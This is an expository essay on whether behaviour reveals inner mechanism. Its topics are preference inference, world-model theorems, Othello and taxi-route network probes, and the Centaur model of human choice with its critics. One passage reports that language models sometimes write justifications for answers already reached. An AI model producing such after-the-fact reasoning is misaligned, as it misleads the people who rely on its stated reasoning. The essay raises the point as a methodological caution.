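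Frederick Hayes-Roth and Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1979. Hayes-Roth objected that an imitation of this kind contains the original theory, so it is hardly a competitor. The extra conversions should also take time. Anderson argued that nobody has measured the steps separately, so a theorist can assume they are as fast as she needs. Pylyshyn objected to this freedom. He wanted theorists to build their models from a fixed set of basic operations whose speeds carry over from one task to another, because a theorist who picks new speeds for each experiment has only described the results.

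These replies don't refute Anderson's proof, but it shows only that every theory has some rival, which may be contrived. The parallel search with shared capacity is more troubling, because it contains no hidden serial search and many psychologists would find it plausible on other grounds. But plausible rivals can sometimes be ruled out with more data. The idea that people predict film takings from two remembered cases fitted the original data well, but not the data Lewandowsky and his colleagues collected by asking each person many more questions.

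### Wanting something or wanting its opposite

Engineers who want a machine to help people often use *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers what people want from what they do. They usually assume that people choose well apart from random slips, although people also make systematic mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) asks what an observer could infer without assuming anything about how rational a person is.

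They describe a person by a *reward function* R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill and all her biases. The observer sees only the policy, π = p(R). Suppose a woman orders soup for lunch every day. Her policy fits at least three accounts:

- She wants soup, and her planner picks the action with the highest reward.
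- She wants anything but soup, and her planner picks the action with the lowest reward.
- She doesn't want anything, and her planner orders soup whatever the reward function is.

The account in which she hates soup works because two minus signs cancel. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R), then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Any reward function fits any policy if the observer can choose the planner. This goes further than the earlier proof that every policy maximises some utility function, because the observer doesn't know whether the agent is trying to maximise anything.

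Watching her for longer won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows her whole policy, including what she would order if the price doubled or the soup ran out. All three accounts predict the same behaviour but differ on what would be good for her, so a machine that relies on the wrong one might bring her soup for years even though she hates it.

One natural response is to choose the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by K, the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter did for environments. Take the sensible pair, which consists of the woman's real tastes and real biases. A program can get her policy from this pair by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines will turn the policy into a trivial pair, such as a planner that ignores rewards and a reward function that is always zero. If all these extra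 lines come to c bits,

K(trivial pair) ≤ K(sensible pair) + c

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is likely to be more complex than the trivial ones, because it has to separate preference from error throughout her life. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible pair has to get the size of each effect right. This part of their argument is not a proof, because nobody has formally defined "sensible". As with universal intelligence, the result depends on the programming language, and in a rigged language the sensible pair could be the shortest.

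Simplicity also barely distinguishes the sensible pair from its opposite, which needs only two extra minus signs. Counting the time a program takes to run doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the trivial pairs, but it still allows mixtures in which the reward function accounts for what she does on some days and the planner directly specifies her actions on the others.

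To select the sensible pair, the observer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a belief about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting reasonably. The most common is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. On that assumption, the woman probably likes soup, but a smoker who keeps failing to quit would appear to want to smoke. Theorists can allow for this by also assuming particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Because people often agree about one another's mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share such assumptions.

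Looking inside the person might also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand that only one unlikely combination could beat, and she stays in although her opponent Bob is playing very confidently. Perhaps she wants money and judges from the cards that she will win. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win, and judges from his manner that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, someone reading its code could check whether it stays in when its estimated chance of winning is above one half or below it. This works only if the number labelled "chance of winning" really represents that estimate, and brain cells have no such labels. Her play on other evenings would probably reveal her motive too, but only to someone who already assumes that she isn't trying to thwart her own wishes.

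An engineer who could find and replace the reward function could test the three accounts more directly. If the new function rewards salad, a planner that maximises reward will order salad, one that minimises it will order something else, and one that ignores rewards will keep ordering soup. Paying the woman to eat salad would not distinguish the accounts, because all three already fit her policy, which includes how she responds to money.

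### The same picture from different networks

A system's planner and reward function do not determine how it carries out its policy. In 2025 Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley compared small neural networks that produce nearly the same outputs in different ways. Each network draws a picture by taking the position of each point and returning its colour.

Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the software bred variations on them over many generations. One lineage produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and his colleagues trained another network to copy it using gradient descent, the standard method of making many small corrections to the weights. The two skulls looked almost identical.

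When the researchers changed individual weights, they found that the networks were organised very differently. In the bred network, changing a single weight could open and close the skull's mouth while leaving the rest of the face intact. Changing a weight in the trained network mostly warped the picture in ways that had little to do with the parts of a face. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the finished skulls, but it would matter to an engineer who wanted to adapt one of the networks to draw a skull with its mouth open.

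Kumar and his colleagues suspect that large networks have the same disorderly organisation, and that it makes them worse at learning and at coming up with new ideas. Their evidence is limited to a few pictures drawn by tiny networks. The skulls do show that networks with closely matching outputs can be very different inside, even when someone can check every point of the picture.

### Evidence that narrows the candidates

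Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, consider when a resemblance between people and models trained on large amounts of data, such as language models, supports claims about how people think. They warn that a model can fit most of the data from an experiment and still fail on the few conditions that psychologists designed to separate two theories. The resemblance can also depend on the measure, since a model's answers may be similar to people's even when the probabilities it gives to words don't correspond to the time people take to read them.

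Errors often reveal more than correct answers do about the method that produced them. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described children whose mistakes in subtraction followed consistent rules. A child who writes 52 − 17 = 45 has probably taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The same method gives the right answer to 58 − 17, so a teacher who set only problems that need no borrowing would never notice it.

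Response times helped Sternberg rule out one kind of parallel search, and some researchers now look for similar evidence in language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. If harder problems take people longer and make a model write more, both might be working in similar ways. Shah and colleagues advise caution, because models sometimes write a justification for an answer they have already reached. The length of the text may also reflect instructions about style or format.

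The behaviour of people with brain damage can rule out a mechanism that fits the behaviour of healthy people. Many psychologists in the 1960s thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. In 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington reported on a man, K.F., who could repeat back only one or two digits but whose long-term learning was normal. Theorists had to drop this assumption or divide short-term memory into parts. Researchers can run similar tests on an artificial neural network by removing a component. If the network then stops making a humanlike error, this shows only that the network needs the component to make that error, because a person might make the same error for a different reason.

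Training history can separate systems that end up behaving alike. An engineer who knew that the bred and trained skulls had very different histories would have had some reason to expect different internal mechanisms. Researchers can also control what a model learns from. If they keep every story like Maxi's out of the training text and the model still correctly predicts where he will look for his chocolate, it can't be repeating an answer from that text. Shah and colleagues recommend comparing models with different training, designs and sizes to find out which differences affect how closely a model matches people. Researchers can use such comparisons only to choose among models that someone has built.

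Internal measurements are the most direct evidence of mechanism, but they need interpreting. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a study by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to detect goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. The classifiers learned from networks trained with either sparse or frequent feedback, on the assumption that sparse feedback makes a network goal-directed. If that assumption is wrong, a classifier could correctly identify how every network was trained without detecting goal-directedness.

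## Whether broad competence requires an internal model of the world

A record of a system's behaviour rarely shows how the system produces it, but might still reveal something about what is inside. If nothing could do well at a wide enough range of tasks without an internal model of its surroundings, a psychologist could conclude that an animal had such a model from a record of its successes alone. Skinner could not then have left the inside of the animal entirely to physiologists, because he could have inferred part of it from his own data.

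A *world model* is information in an agent from which someone could predict how its actions would change its environment. A chess program that can work out the position after any legal move has a world model of chess. The question is whether an agent could be good at many things without a world model.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper called "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their theorem is weaker than its title. It concerns regulators, which respond to the state of a system so as to keep some outcome Z steady. They measured unsteadiness by entropy:

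H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Suppose cold and warm days are equally common. A house is at 20 degrees if the heater is on during a cold day or off during a warm one. It is at 10 degrees if the heater is off on a cold day, and at 30 if the heater is on on a warm day. A regulator that heats only on cold days keeps the house at 20, so the entropy of the temperature, H, is 0. A regulator that decides by tossing a coin each morning produces 10, 20 and 30 degrees with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so H is 1.5 bits.

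If a regulator sometimes gives different responses to the same state, and they lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common. If they lead to the same outcome, it can drop one response and lose nothing. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always responds to a given state in the same way, so its response R is a function of the state S:

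R = h(S)

Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states the result more carefully than Conant and Ashby's title does, limiting it to regulators that are "maximally simple" among the optimal ones. The restriction is needed because, if the house had a gas heater and an electric one, a regulator that tossed a coin to choose between them on cold days would keep the house at 20 degrees even though its choice of heater would not be a function of the weather.

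The function h can also be trivial. In a cellar that stays at 12 degrees whatever the weather, the simplest optimal regulator always leaves the heater off. By Conant and Ashby's definition, this regulator is a model of the weather, though nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. The theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the state of the system exactly. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as very unlikely to hold in real settings.

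Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement theorem in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025). If an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from what it senses. The theorem covers every good regulator, including those that sense only part of their environment, but the beliefs may still be trivial. Virgo and colleagues treat the model as part of a stance that an observer may take, much as Dennett treated beliefs, so a psychologist can't use the theorem to infer an agent's internal mechanisms.

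### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reach a stronger conclusion in *General agents contain world models* by assuming that the agent can do much more than keep one thing steady. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows the current one and has at least two actions to choose from. The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

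A simple goal is to reach some state or take some action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can require the agent to achieve several simple goals in order, and the number in the sequence is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with probability at least (1 − δ)q, where q is the best possible policy's probability of success. This requirement is a *regret bound*, and δ is the agent's maximum failure rate.

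Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. An investigator who doesn't know this figure, and can't read the robot's program, asks it to do either of two things:

- turn left, then try the door ten times and get through at most k times
- turn right, then try the door ten times and get through more than k times

The robot can't affect whether the door opens, so its chance of success with each option follows from the binomial distribution:

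| k | At most k | More than k |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

A robot that always picks the likelier option turns right until k reaches 7, and then turns left. The investigator repeats the request with k at 0, 1, 2 and so on, notes where the robot first turns left, and divides by ten. She gets 0.7 without ever watching it push the door. (The exact match is partly luck, since ten pushes can only give her a multiple of 0.1.)

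If the robot's failure rate may be as high as 0.5, it can choose the worse option whenever that option has at least half the chance of the better one. In the table this is true only when k is 6 or 7, so the robot must first turn left at 6, 7 or 8, and her estimate must be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. More generally, if p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate,

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

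A goal with ten pushes has depth 21, because the robot has to turn once and then, on each attempt, reach the door and get a particular result. With p at 0.7 and δ at 0.5, the error can be at most about 0.20 for ten pushes and about 0.02 for a thousand. Even an agent that is guaranteed only 1% of the best possible chance of success must reveal the probability to within 0.02 if the guarantee holds for goals of depth 105,000.

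The agent may know little about rare events. If the door opened on only one push in a thousand, the bound for a thousand pushes and a failure rate of 0.5 would be 0.0014, which is larger than the probability itself (0.001).

The requirement does not apply to short-sighted agents. If all an agent's goals concern the next step, it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that we can learn nothing about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if they are always the best ones. For example, if every action has the same effects, any choice is as good as any other whatever the probabilities are, so no pattern of choices can rule out any value.

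One reason for caution is that the robot's goals are almost questions about probability, so an agent unsurprisingly needs to know the probabilities to do well at them. The proof requires competence at only a small set of such goals, and Richens and colleagues expect that other sets would also work. But they haven't shown that success at ordinary jobs, such as delivering parcels, would be enough.

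They also tried a simpler version of the method on agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. Even so, the average error for goals of depth 50 fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. But these agents were built to plan with an explicit model, so the experiment supports the method of recovering a model. It isn't evidence that agents built without a model acquire one.

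### Extensions and limits

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose at random. For the latter, the failure rate has to be below 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin between two options has, on average, at least half the better option's chance of success, so it can meet a weaker standard without knowing which option is better. Below that limit, randomising slows the recovery of the probabilities but doesn't prevent it.

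Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any real agent is competent enough for the original theorem. They prove that if an imperfect agent decides only from its current state and goal, no bound below 1 on its failure rate holds for goals of every depth. This makes a single bound for all tasks look unrealistic, though it doesn't contradict the original theorem, which assumes a bound only up to some chosen depth. They therefore test the agent on one transition at a time. An agent could model the sticky door accurately but get the lift completely wrong.

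In one demonstration, an agent moved through a maze of 625 cells. When a key and a door were placed where it had passed the test, it fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When a pen and paper were placed where it had failed, it often went round in loops. However, the test requires the true transition probabilities, or a good estimate of them, so it can't be used to certify an agent where nobody has measured them.

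They also prove that when an agent does badly, its choices would be good ones under some incorrect model of the world. If the robot keeps betting that the door will open four times in ten, it may believe the door is stickier than it is, or it may know the truth and plan badly. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar problem with preferences, which an observer can't distinguish from mistakes by watching what someone does.

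### Whether the recovered model is inside the agent

The investigator's 0.7 could simply summarize the robot's choices. Suppose one robot stores the number 0.7 and calculates the odds for each request. Another stores a list: turn right for k up to 6, turn left from 7 on. They make the same choices, so the investigator recovers the same probability from both. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, that probability is an intervening variable, but it would become a hypothetical construct if she claimed that the robot stores and uses it.

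Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Their claim does more than redescribe the policy, because the number recovered from the policy has to match the real door. Whatever produces the policy must contain that information in some form, and the information must have come from somewhere, whether through the robot, its designers or its evolutionary history. A theorist can infer this from behaviour alone, but not whether the information takes the form of a number, a map or a list.

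Cifuentes notes that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially, roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. No physical agent could be competent at all of them by storing a separate entry for each, because there would be too many entries, which is also why nobody could build Block's lookup machine. But an agent might combine a few thousand partial rules without having anything an engineer would call a map.

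The theorem also leaves out some causal knowledge. Suppose pushing the door sets off a light and a buzzer at the same time. An agent can learn that they come on together, and plan well, without knowing whether the light triggers the buzzer or the buzzer triggers the light. It would need to know this to predict the effect of cutting a wire. In earlier work, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model. An agent therefore needs more knowledge to cope with new environments than to pursue new goals in a familiar one.

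### Robots without a central model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought that most AI researchers put far too much effort into internal models, and found it "better to use the world as its own model". In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), he described robots made of layers of simple behaviour, such as wandering and avoiding obstacles. The layers ran side by side, with no central map or plan. Jordanous's history of Brooks's work, *Intelligence without Representation* (2020), describes a robot called Herbert that collected drink cans in the MIT laboratories. It followed walls, avoided whatever it met, and used its arm to pick up objects that its sensors detected. Because Herbert had no map, it didn't need to update one when people moved about or left things in new places.

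Brooks was making a claim about mechanism, although his view is sometimes taken to support ignoring what is inside an agent. He specified each layer of his robots and thought that insects, and much of the human mind, had a similar organisation. Finding a central model in an insect's brain could refute him, but it would not have troubled Skinner. Brooks also did not reject every kind of representation. Jordanous quotes his later statement that a robot may contain "representations which are partial models of the world".

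Herbert had only one job, so it isn't a counterexample to the general-agents theorem. The dispute is over how wide a range of tasks Brooks's method could handle. In his reply to Brooks, "Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?" (1991), the philosopher and cognitive scientist David Kirsh accepted that *concept-free control*, in which a creature responds to what it senses without classifying it or reasoning about it, could explain much skilled activity. He thought it would reach a limit in tasks that depend on things the creature can't currently sense, on what other agents will do, or on advice and instructions. Herbert could sense the can it picked up, but to leave a half-full can for someone who has gone to answer the phone, it would need some internal state that stood for the absent person.

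The theorem partly supports Kirsh. When the delivery robot gets the request, it can't sense how often the door will open, so it needs information from earlier. But this information doesn't have to be a concept or be stored in one central place. One layer could store what the robot has learned about the door and another what it has learned about the corridor, which is close to what Brooks allowed.

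### Reading a game board from a network

Researchers have looked for world models in networks that nobody designed to have them. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The researchers trained the network to predict the next move using only lists of moves, such as "D3, C5", without giving it the rules or any description of the board.

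After a network was trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games doesn't explain this accuracy. Another network was trained without any games that started with one particular move out of the four possible openings. When tested on games that started with that move, it made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

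Li and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The best classifiers got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about a quarter for a network with random weights. A powerful classifier might itself compute the board from traces of the moves, so they also altered the activity to change the colour of one disc and checked which moves the network then predicted as legal. The alteration reduced the average difference between its predictions and the legal moves on the changed board from 2.68 moves to 0.12. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which could not have appeared in the network's training data.

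Simple linear classifiers had done badly, with an error rate of about 20%, when researchers first used them to detect whether each disc was black or white, which is how players describe the board. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that the network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, and that linear classifiers can read this very accurately.

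This is good evidence that the network represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves, but weaker evidence that it has a general rule for how moves change the board. In 2024 Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two colleagues argued that an Othello network updates the board using many narrow rules, each covering a particular move and a few nearby squares, rather than one general rule.

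### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks that predict well have a coherent map. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan. One learned from about 3 million shortest routes, another from 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes in traffic, and a third from 91 million random journeys. Nearly every turn each network proposed was possible on the real streets.

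Two routes that reach the same junction and have the same destination allow the same turns from then on, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. The network trained on shortest routes did this for only about 10% of the pairs tested, and the one trained on random journeys for about 50%. Yet a classifier given the first network's internal activity identified the current junction about 91% of the time. So being able to read a location from a network doesn't guarantee that the network treats it consistently. The map the researchers reconstructed from its routes had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over others where Manhattan has no flyovers.

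The incoherence also affected its behaviour. When it was forced to take a different turn at 1% of steps, the share of journeys it completed correctly fell from about 99% to about two thirds. The network trained on random journeys was hardly affected. The variety of its training journeys probably mattered more than its far larger amount of data, because the network trained on 31 million routes did no better than the one trained on 3 million. These results fit the general-agents theorem, since the network without a coherent map was good only at a narrow range of tasks and did much worse when tested beyond them.

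In 2025 Vafa and another group of colleagues trained a network on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' future positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a simple formula that matched its answers. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The formulas they found were complicated, bore no resemblance to Newton's, and changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

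The network may still have learned something general. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses before anyone knew about gravitational force, so good predictions of position don't require Newton's law. In a 2026 follow-up, "From Kepler to Newton", Ziming Liu and colleagues changed how such networks represent positions and added noise to their training data, and the networks learned to fit ellipses. When the researchers also limited each network to the planet's most recent positions, it developed internal quantities corresponding to Newton's forces. Both kinds of network could predict orbits, and the researchers could tell which physics each one used only by examining its internals.

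### One model or many rules

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires a useful world model to predict how the environment changes when someone intervenes in it, not only which observations tend to occur together. The first taxi network did badly by this standard because it handled forced turns, a mild intervention, poorly. But a large enough collection of partial rules could also handle forced turns, so passing one such test isn't enough to show that an agent has a single model.

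The complexity of a network's internal mechanisms may help to show whether it has memorised cases or learned a general rule. In *grokking*, a network that seems to have only memorised its training examples suddenly begins to get new examples right after much more training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that the network usually becomes simpler inside as this happens, as if it had replaced a collection of cases with a rule. Since one model can contain both crude and general mechanisms, the answer may differ from task to task.

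A more direct test is to correct one fact and count how much of the behaviour changes with it. Suppose a network can plan many journeys, 100 of which cross a bridge that has now closed. If the network uses one map, a researcher who finds the bridge in its internal activity and removes it should see nearly all 100 journeys take another route, while the rest stay the same. If it has separate rules for separate journeys, she may have to correct them one at a time. She can run a similar test without examining the network's internals by telling it about the closure before asking for each route, but a network with many rules might pass if one of them happened to deal with closed bridges. To rule that out, she would have to try other changes, such as a flooded tunnel or a new one-way street.

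## Whether a model fitted to human behaviour holds in new experiments

Vafa's first taxi network proposed legal turns almost every time, but completed far fewer journeys when researchers forced it off its usual routes. Similarly, a model of human behaviour may predict what people do in the experiments it learned from, but fail when a psychologist lengthens a list or changes the instructions. If such models predicted behaviour accurately in new conditions, Skinner's plan to predict behaviour without describing inner processes would look much more practical than it did in 1953.

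The best-known test case is Centaur, which a team led by Marcel Binz presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). The team says Centaur can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

### Ten million choices

Binz and colleagues compiled a dataset called Psych-101 from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people had made 10,681,650 choices. They converted the experiments into text by hand. The text for each participant's session gives, in order, the instructions, what the person saw on each trial, which key they pressed and what happened next. In some experiments people choose between slot machines. In others they decide whether a letter matches the one two places earlier, or pick the odd one out of three objects.

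The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with about 70 billion weights. They kept those weights fixed and trained a set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. During training, they scored only the model's predictions of participants' responses, so Centaur learned to predict which key a person would press, not the wording of the instructions.

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) have much the same worry about Centaur as Skinner had about adjustable constants, because its base model has about 7,000 weights for every choice in the data. Even the roughly 100 million weights added to the base model outnumber the choices by ten to one. Binz and colleagues guarded against this by training on 90% of the participants in each experiment and testing on the other 10%. A model that had only memorised its training sessions would do badly on new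 participants.

### How well it predicted new people

Binz and colleagues scored each prediction by its *negative log-likelihood*, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower scores are better. If a model gives 80% to one slot machine and 20% to the other, it scores

−ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 if she picks the first, and −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 if she picks the second

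A model that gives each machine a 50% probability always scores 0.69, where lower is better. A model that is 80% confident in every prediction but right only half the time averages 0.92, so unjustified confidence scores worse than guessing.

The average scores were:

| | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
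| Third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

On familiar experiments, Centaur's score of 0.44 is what a model would get by giving each choice people actually made a probability of 64%. The equivalent is 56% for Llama without the fine-tuning and 57% for the cognitive models. The cognitive models were explicit theories that psychologists had written for particular tasks, such as prospect theory for gambles. Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments where the team compared them.

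The team compared the model with 14 cognitive and statistical models, which covered most but not all of the experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, group the experiments into 46 tasks and count 38 with a published cognitive model. Orr and colleagues add that none of the rival models came from Soar or ACT-R, two long-running projects to model many tasks with one set of mental components.

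The cognitive models were also at a disadvantage because each used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur was given a person's earlier choices and could adjust to her. Binz and colleagues' own analysis of two experiments suggests that this mattered. They estimated a *noise ceiling*, the best score anyone could expect given how inconsistent people's choices are. Suppose 70% of people take the safe option in a gamble. A model given only the gamble can do no better than predict "safe" with 70% confidence, for an average score of 0.61. But if the same 70% take the safe option every time, a model that is also given a person's earlier choices can predict her next one almost perfectly.

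Centaur beat the estimated ceiling in both experiments because it used patterns in earlier choices. When it had to predict each choice separately, it only matched the cognitive models and got about halfway to the ceiling. A behaviourist can accept this result, since Skinner wanted his laws to include a person's history. The result also suggests that the cognitive models might have closed much of the gap if they had been able to adjust to each person.

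### Three steps away from the training data

Binz and colleagues next tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. One was a new version of the *two-step task*, with magic carpets in place of the spaceships used in Psych-101. In the spaceship version, a player chooses one of two ships. Each usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other planet on about 30% of trips. On arrival, the player chooses one of two aliens, whose chances of giving treasure drift over time. If a rare trip leads to treasure, a player who thinks about the routes will switch ships, because the other ship usually goes to that planet, while a player who just repeats rewarded choices will stay with the same ship. Centaur still predicted people's choices in the magic carpet version better than the models it was compared with.

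Another test added a third slot machine to a task that Centaur had been trained on with two. The cognitive model did hardly better than guessing evenly among the three options, which scores 1.10. The researchers had set its parameters from the two-machine version, so this is a fair test of whether that particular theory transfers. The test was easier for Centaur, because Psych-101 also contained tasks with more than three machines.

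The test least like the training data used logic questions based on the American law school admission test, and Psych-101 contained no logical reasoning. Fine-tuning improved the score from 1.92 to 1.65. But the admission test's questions normally have five possible answers, and a model that gave each one a 20% probability would score 1.61. If the experiment kept the usual format, Centaur did slightly worse than guessing. That can happen when a model assigns a high probability to the correct answer and people choose a wrong one. The improvement would then show that Centaur's predictions had become less overconfident, which is useful but much less than an account of how people reason.

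Centaur's average score was better than Llama's in all six further experiments, on subjects such as moral choices and economic games, though in one the difference was small enough to be chance.

### Using a black box to correct a theory

Binz and colleagues don't claim that Centaur is a theory of the mind. They describe turning it into one as the next step and give an example of how it could help.

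Binz and colleagues chose an experiment in which people choose between two products, each rated good (1) or bad (0) by four experts. The experts are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The original study had considered three strategies: weight each rating by the expert's accuracy, count the good ratings, or follow the best expert who rated the two products differently. Binz and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason in writing, to explain people's choices. One explanation it generated was that people count the good ratings and follow the best expert only to break a tie.

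A formal version of this rule fitted the choices better than the three original strategies, but much worse than Centaur. On a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, it scored 181.7 against Centaur's 72.5. The researchers then looked at the ten choices where Centaur beat the rule by most. In all of them, the person had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a better expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a mixture. A product with ratings x₁ to x₄ gets the value

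σ(x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.25x₃ + 0.125x₄) + (1 − σ)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

where σ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the person favours the better experts over a simple count. Suppose product A has the ratings 1, 0, 0, 1 and product B has 0, 1, 1, 1. The first bracket favours A by 0.25 and the second favours B by 1, so a person prefers A only if σ is above 0.8. This formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and anyone can read it.

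This is a success for the method, because Centaur showed that the leftover choices were predictable and where to look for the pattern. But the researchers conclude that people combine two shortcuts rather than weighting the experts, and the formula can't distinguish the two because its two brackets add up to a single weighted sum. With σ at 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.55, 0.325 and about 0.21. Someone who mixes two shortcuts would make the same choices as someone who trusts the best expert much more than the others. Centaur helped to find a better description of behaviour, but the mechanism remained as uncertain as it was in Anderson's argument about images.

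### Recalling 256 digits

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, value Psych-101 but think Centaur's creators never tested the model severely. Bowers and colleagues gave it simple tasks with unusual conditions or absurd instructions, and it behaved as no person could. It recalled up to 256 digits, according to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025), while people usually manage about seven. It also responded in 1 millisecond when told to, which O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* as "superhuman reaction times".

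The digit-span result is the more serious failure. Psych-101 contains digit-span experiments, so Centaur was trained on many examples of people forgetting digits. Its training data presumably included no attempts at 256 digits, because testers normally stop once a person starts failing. A theory with a limited memory store would predict failure at any great length. Centaur has no such store, and the digits are still in its input when it has to repeat them.

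The millisecond response is partly due to how the model works. Some transcripts in Psych-101 include response times, such as a key press after 753 milliseconds, and Centaur can generate a number where the time would appear. Orr and colleagues point out that this number is only the next piece of predicted text and doesn't measure anything. But a person asked to respond in 1 millisecond would fail, so a good simulation of a person should fail too.

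Binz and colleagues had instead used Centaur's uncertainty about each choice to predict nearly four million response times, since people tend to take longer over choices they find uncertain. Their statistical model accounted for 87% of the variation using Centaur's uncertainty, 77% using the cognitive models' and 75% using Llama's. This is good evidence that Centaur's uncertainty predicts response times in ordinary trials, but it gives no reason to expect sensible times under instructions that no participant received.

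Both failures are wrong predictions about behaviour, and Skinner would have counted them as such, so one can accept them without accepting that psychology must describe mechanisms. They do show why a theory with a mechanism might hold better in new experiments, because the same memory limit applies to a list of seven digits and a list of 256.

### Taking away the instructions

Other critics tested what information Centaur uses. In 2025, Xie and Zhu reduced the text to a record of the person's past choices, and Liu and Ding removed the instructions or replaced them with misleading ones, each pair using four experiments. Centaur kept much of its accuracy without the instructions, and in some tasks the past choices alone were enough. This raised the suspicion that the model exploits habits in sequences of key presses, such as repeating the last one, and ignores the experiment.

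Oh and Gobet tested this suspicion more widely, though on smaller models of their own rather than Centaur. They fine-tuned these models on Psych-101 and then removed information from the text in stages. First they took out the instructions. Next they also hid what the person saw and was told, so that "84 points" became "some points", but kept the layout. Finally they left only the past choices and a list of the available keys.

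They measured how much of a model's advantage over chance survived each stage:

R = (ln k − score after removal) / (ln k − original score)

Here k is the number of options and ln k is the score for giving each option equal probability. R is 1 if the model scores as well as it did originally and 0 if it does no better than chance. Averaged over 27 experiments, R was 0.84 without instructions, −0.12 with the content hidden and −0.26 with only past choices. Lower scores are better, so for a two-option task where a model originally scored 0.50, these averages would correspond to scores of about 0.53, 0.72 and 0.74, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

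In Oh and Gobet's detailed results, hiding the content accounts for 75.7% of the total loss, removing the instructions for 12.5% and removing the layout for 11.7%. Their summary instead describes the 75.7% as the share of the models' learned information that hiding the content destroys. Hiding the content removes more than 75.7% of the models' original advantage over chance, since R drops from 0.84 to below zero.

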